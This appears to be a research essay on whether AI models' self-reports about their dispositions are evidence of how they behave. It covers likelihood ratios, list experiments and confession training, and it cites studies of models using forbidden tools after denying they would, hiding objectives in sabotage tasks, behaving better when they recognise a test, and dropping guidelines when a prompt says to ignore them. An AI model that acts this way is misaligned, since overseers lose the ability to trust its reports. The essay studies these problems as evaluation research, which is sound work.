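In an invented example, 500 models comply with a rule and 500 don't. When asked whether they would break it, 98% of the compliant models and 90% of the others answer "I would not", so compliant models are about 1.09 times as likely to give that answer (0.98/0.90). The answer comes from 490 compliant models and 450 non-compliant ones, so it raises the probability that a model is compliant from 0.5 to only about 0.52 (490/940).

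Any answer other than the denial would be much stronger evidence. Only 10 compliant models give such an answer, compared with 50 non-compliant ones, so the probability of compliance would drop to 0.17. The question can therefore be worth asking even though the usual answer is weak evidence.

Repeating the question adds little evidence. Ten independent denials would raise the probability to 0.70, but a model that has learned to deny something will usually deny it every time. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions about themselves were poor but very consistent, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95.

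If every model denies a behaviour, the probability of a denial is 1 whether or not the model would do it. The likelihood ratio is therefore also 1, and the denial doesn't change the odds, even when it is true. PropensityBench came close to this case, since models almost uniformly denied that they would use a forbidden tool under pressure. Three of the 12 model entries (Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, and GPT-5.5 with and without it) never used one in the final test. The other nine did in at least some conditions.

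A self-report can even be evidence that it is false. In the word-sorting task that Kocielnik and colleagues used, models sorted more stereotypically in the conditions where they stated a stronger intention to be unbiased. Anyone who knows this should treat a strong statement of that intention as a sign of more bias.

### What a listener normally assumes

Linguists use a similar rule to model ordinary conversation. A listener weighs each possible state of the speaker by how likely someone in that state would be to choose those words. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something implies that you believe it.

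The 12 models tested mostly recognised that such sentences are odd. They accepted the sentence far more often when the speaker was only reading its first half aloud from a worksheet (53 percentage points more with reasoning switched on). But they don't seem to have reached these judgements by thinking about the speaker. When asked what a woman could say if her evidence showed that something was true but she didn't believe it, the models had her assert that it was false. Yet when asked who might say the odd sentence, they included the same woman.

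Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. A person's "I would not" is informative largely because most people feel some obligation to mean it. If a model has learned only which sentences are acceptable, a listener can't assume that the model's assertions carry the same obligation.

### Trained answers

Developers choose many of the sentences from which models learn to describe themselves. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" appears in published training data. It appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection similar to OLMo 2's initial training data, but roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the example conversations later used to train OLMo 2 to act as an assistant.

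The finished assistant, a small model with about 1 billion parameters, denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. Even when the prompt asked for a one-word answer without hedging, it claimed to be conscious nine times. Nobody can check which answer is right, but a formatting instruction presumably doesn't change whether a model is conscious.

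Šekrst argues that a self-description is evidence for what it reports only if it is about the system producing it and depends on the state it describes. By this standard, trained denials are no better evidence than trained claims. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related "gaming problem", which is that human writing contains so many descriptions of inner life that a model can reproduce them whether or not they apply to it.

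This standard seems too strict for dispositions. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for weapons may also train it to say that it refuses them. The statement doesn't depend on the refusals, but both come from the same decision, so the statement is some evidence that the model will refuse. This evidence is fragile because later training could weaken the refusals without changing the statement, which would then no longer be true.

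A self-report can also vary with something other than the state it is supposed to describe. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models estimated their own temperature setting. Whatever the real setting was, they generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, so their estimates matched what anyone could have guessed from reading the sentence.

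### Norms on single acts and norms on many acts

The rule "never lie" applies to each act separately, whereas "choose evenly" applies to many acts together. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o one rule of each kind in the same prompt, it never named a forbidden number but did not choose evenly. A model's failure to choose randomly is therefore little reason to expect it to break a rule such as "never lie".

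The habit of settling on one answer may even help with such rules. If a model would tell the truth in some situation 70% of the time and lie 30%, training that pushes the likelier reply close to 100% will make it almost always tell the truth there. The same training would make it almost always lie if the lie had been likelier.

Direct tests of a single-act norm can also be more informative than any number of denials. Blandfort and Pawar ran 24 variants of scenarios that tempt a model into blackmail and similar acts, 20 times each. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action. If the runs were independent, 480 runs without a harmful action rule out an average rate above about 0.6% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to those scenarios and assumes that the models didn't behave better because they recognised a test.

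Even-handedness has to be judged across many decisions, but it doesn't always require randomness. The DiscrimEval test has 70 templates for decisions about loans, jobs, parole and other matters. It compares how often a model decides in favour of applicants from different groups with how often it decides in favour of a 40-year-old white man. A single decision can't reveal a difference between groups. But a model could pass without choosing randomly, because if it ignored race, sex and age, it would give matched applicants the same decision.

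Other fairness norms do require variety, such as those for breaking ties between equally good applicants or spreading the correct answers in an exam over four positions. The lesson from random numbers applies directly to these norms.

Self-reports about values also have problems that self-reports about random numbers don't. Training rewards models for giving approved answers about their values, so a model becomes more likely to give those answers even if it doesn't act on them. A model with aims its developers would reject might also have a reason to hide them.

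Blandfort and Pawar used a survey technique called a list experiment to check whether models held back incriminating answers. The model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many of them it would perform. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimated rate for that behaviour, though no single answer reveals whether the model counted it. Across six smaller models and four evaluations, these estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with the models' actual behaviour (95% interval −0.09 to 0.10). Giving the models deniability therefore did not uncover hidden self-knowledge, though the researchers can't fully rule out strategic misreporting.

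### Two opposite mistakes

A model's correct statement about a behaviour does not show how the model will behave. GPT-4o accurately described a 70/30 split, but that was no sign that it would produce one, and models that understand why bias is wrong can still show it.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failure that the statement was insincere. Schwitzgebel imagines Ben, who reads that the bridge on his route to work will be closed for a month and realises he needs another route. He drives towards the bridge anyway on each of the next two days. If Ben had told a colleague about the closure, we wouldn't accuse him of lying. A sincere person with a strong habit may be as likely to make this error as an insincere one. If so, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the error is not evidence of insincerity.

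Showing that a model lied requires separate evidence of what it holds to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) gets this by asking related questions under neutral conditions and checking that the answers agree. If the model then asserts the opposite under pressure, the benchmark counts that as a lie. If the model was also wrong under neutral conditions, it may simply be mistaken. The method works only when the neutral answers agree, which happens more often with larger models.

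In an example Schwitzgebel takes from Gilbert Ryle, a skater who believes that the ice is thin would normally warn other skaters. The skater might keep quiet because he hasn't seen them, or because he would enjoy watching them fall in, and still believe that the ice is thin. But if we excuse every failure like this, we can't predict anything from what someone believes. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation about how believers normally act useless.

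A self-report's usefulness depends on who is using it. Knowing that a model would choose evenly among applicants if it had a random number helps an engineer who can supply one, but it doesn't help applicants the model has already passed over.

### What counts as holding a value

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, contrasts two views of belief. On the intellectualist view, endorsing a claim is enough, or nearly enough, to believe it. On the pragmatic view, a full believer must also act accordingly. Schwitzgebel prefers the pragmatic view because it directs attention to what matters most about belief. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model has the same reason to prefer it, since what the model does will affect them more than what it endorses.

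Dispositional theories of desire lead to a similar conclusion. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this view, stating a value is only one of many relevant acts. Some dispositional theories, such as the one in Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, also include dispositions to have certain experiences, so even perfect conduct might not settle whether a model believes anything.

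Smolin and Wilder start from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. This view fits their finding that capable models' stated probabilities are a fairly good guide to their decisions. A model's statements about the world can therefore be good evidence of how it will decide, even if its statements about itself are not.

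Weaker models sometimes seemed to express the same hidden belief on different scales. A model might put an event at 60% and then turn down a bet that would be attractive at that probability. If the distortion is consistent, someone who has worked out how to correct it could still use the self-report.

The belief itself may also change, so that a person's confidence depends on the situation. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* defends this view of people who say that death is not bad but tremble when it comes near. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves no answer to what such people believe in general, for example while mowing the lawn. The objection seems weaker for language models, which do nothing between calls. How often a model acts a certain way in each setting may be all there is to know.

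*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) argues against Schwitzgebel that there are several kinds of cases between belief and disbelief, each with its own explanation. Someone who has forgotten a fact may only need a reminder, but a reminder would do much less for a professor who already knows about her bias. Even if a list of tendencies is the most accurate description of a system, anyone who wants to change the system has to find out why it acts as it does.

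### Six tests

In another invented example, an assistant states that it treats equally qualified applicants evenly. In 200 independent calls about the same two applicants, it recommends the first-listed applicant 170 times. It may be unable to choose evenly, or it may be able to but not do so in this setting. Its statement may also be a misreport, whatever causes the uneven choices.

| Test | One possible result | Another possible result |
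|---|---|---|
| Add a fresh random number to the prompt for breaking ties | The split becomes even: the assistant lacked only the number | The split stays the same: it can't use the number, or doesn't see a tie |
| Change the format by listing the applicants in the opposite order | It now favours the other applicant: the bias is towards a position | It favours the same applicant: something in that person's details matters |
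| Ask about fairness in a separate conversation from the task | It chooses evenly only if the question comes first: the question works as an instruction | It chooses the same way in both cases: the question has little effect |
| Ask how evenly AI assistants in general would choose | The answer is the same: the statement may be general knowledge or a shared norm | The answer about itself fits its conduct better: it may have information about itself |
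| Repeat both the question and the task | The statement varies: a single answer was a poor guide | The statement never varies: it is stable but may still be false |
| Train it briefly on even choices of another kind | Its choices between applicants improve: the ability was there or was easy to add | Only the trained kind improves: the training taught something narrow |

Several of these results need careful interpretation. Strong models can usually turn a supplied random number into a fair choice, so if the split stays uneven, the more likely explanation is that the assistant sees one applicant as better. Changing the format of a questionnaire is a less clear test than changing the order of two names. Contreras warns that surveys may bring out a "survey-taking" persona. If they do, a disagreement between formats may show little about self-description itself.

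Moving the question to a separate conversation removes its effect on the task, but the question can still affect the state it asks about. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes to track states such as happiness and boredom in eight small and mid-sized models over 100 conversations each. At some points they asked the model to rate the state from 0 to 9. Where ratings and probes were clearly related, the probed state before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, while the probed state after it explained 13.6%. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the probed states just as much as a question about feelings did. The study tracked passing states rather than dispositions, but asking a model about its intentions could shift its answers in the same way.

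Brief training can show whether a model is withholding something. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to admit their factual errors. When later questioned about hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, the models were more likely to confess, even under pressure to conceal them. A model is unlikely to give accurate details of an objective it has no information about, so a detailed, accurate confession suggests that the model was misreporting earlier rather than ignorant of the objective.

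Such training could also make denials stronger evidence. In the example with 1,000 models, suppose the training cut denials among the non-compliant models from 90% to 20% and left the compliant ones at 98%. The likelihood ratio of "I would not" would rise from 1.09 to 4.9, and the probability of compliance given that answer would rise from 0.52 to 0.83. Researchers would have to check that compliant models didn't start making false confessions, and measure behaviour again, since training can change it.

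Some mismatches are the researcher's fault. Blandfort and Pawar list eight points where a prediction can go wrong, and the model's access to information about itself is only one of them. The researcher may word the question badly, misread the answer or score the behaviour inaccurately.

### Validating self-reports

Some proposals don't rely on what a model says about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts methods from research on animals, which can't describe their states, to test whether a model can strategically use knowledge of its internal states. Leading models released since early 2024 show increasingly strong evidence of some of these abilities. This approach avoids learned self-descriptions, but a model that can use information about itself won't necessarily report it truthfully.

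Atkinson and colleagues compare the parts of a network behind a model's choices with the parts behind its reports. They propose using this comparison when behaviour is hard to check, for example because it is too rare to observe. The comparison would not require anyone to read the report either. If the method works beyond the simple preferences they studied, the same sentence from two models could deserve different weight, depending on the result of the comparison.

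Any method of weighing self-reports as evidence needs models whose behaviour is known, because the likelihood ratio compares how often models with a disposition make a given statement with how often models without it do. Researchers can create both kinds deliberately. But a model with a planted flaw may describe itself differently from one that acquired the same flaw in ordinary training, so a ratio measured on the first could be badly wrong for the second.
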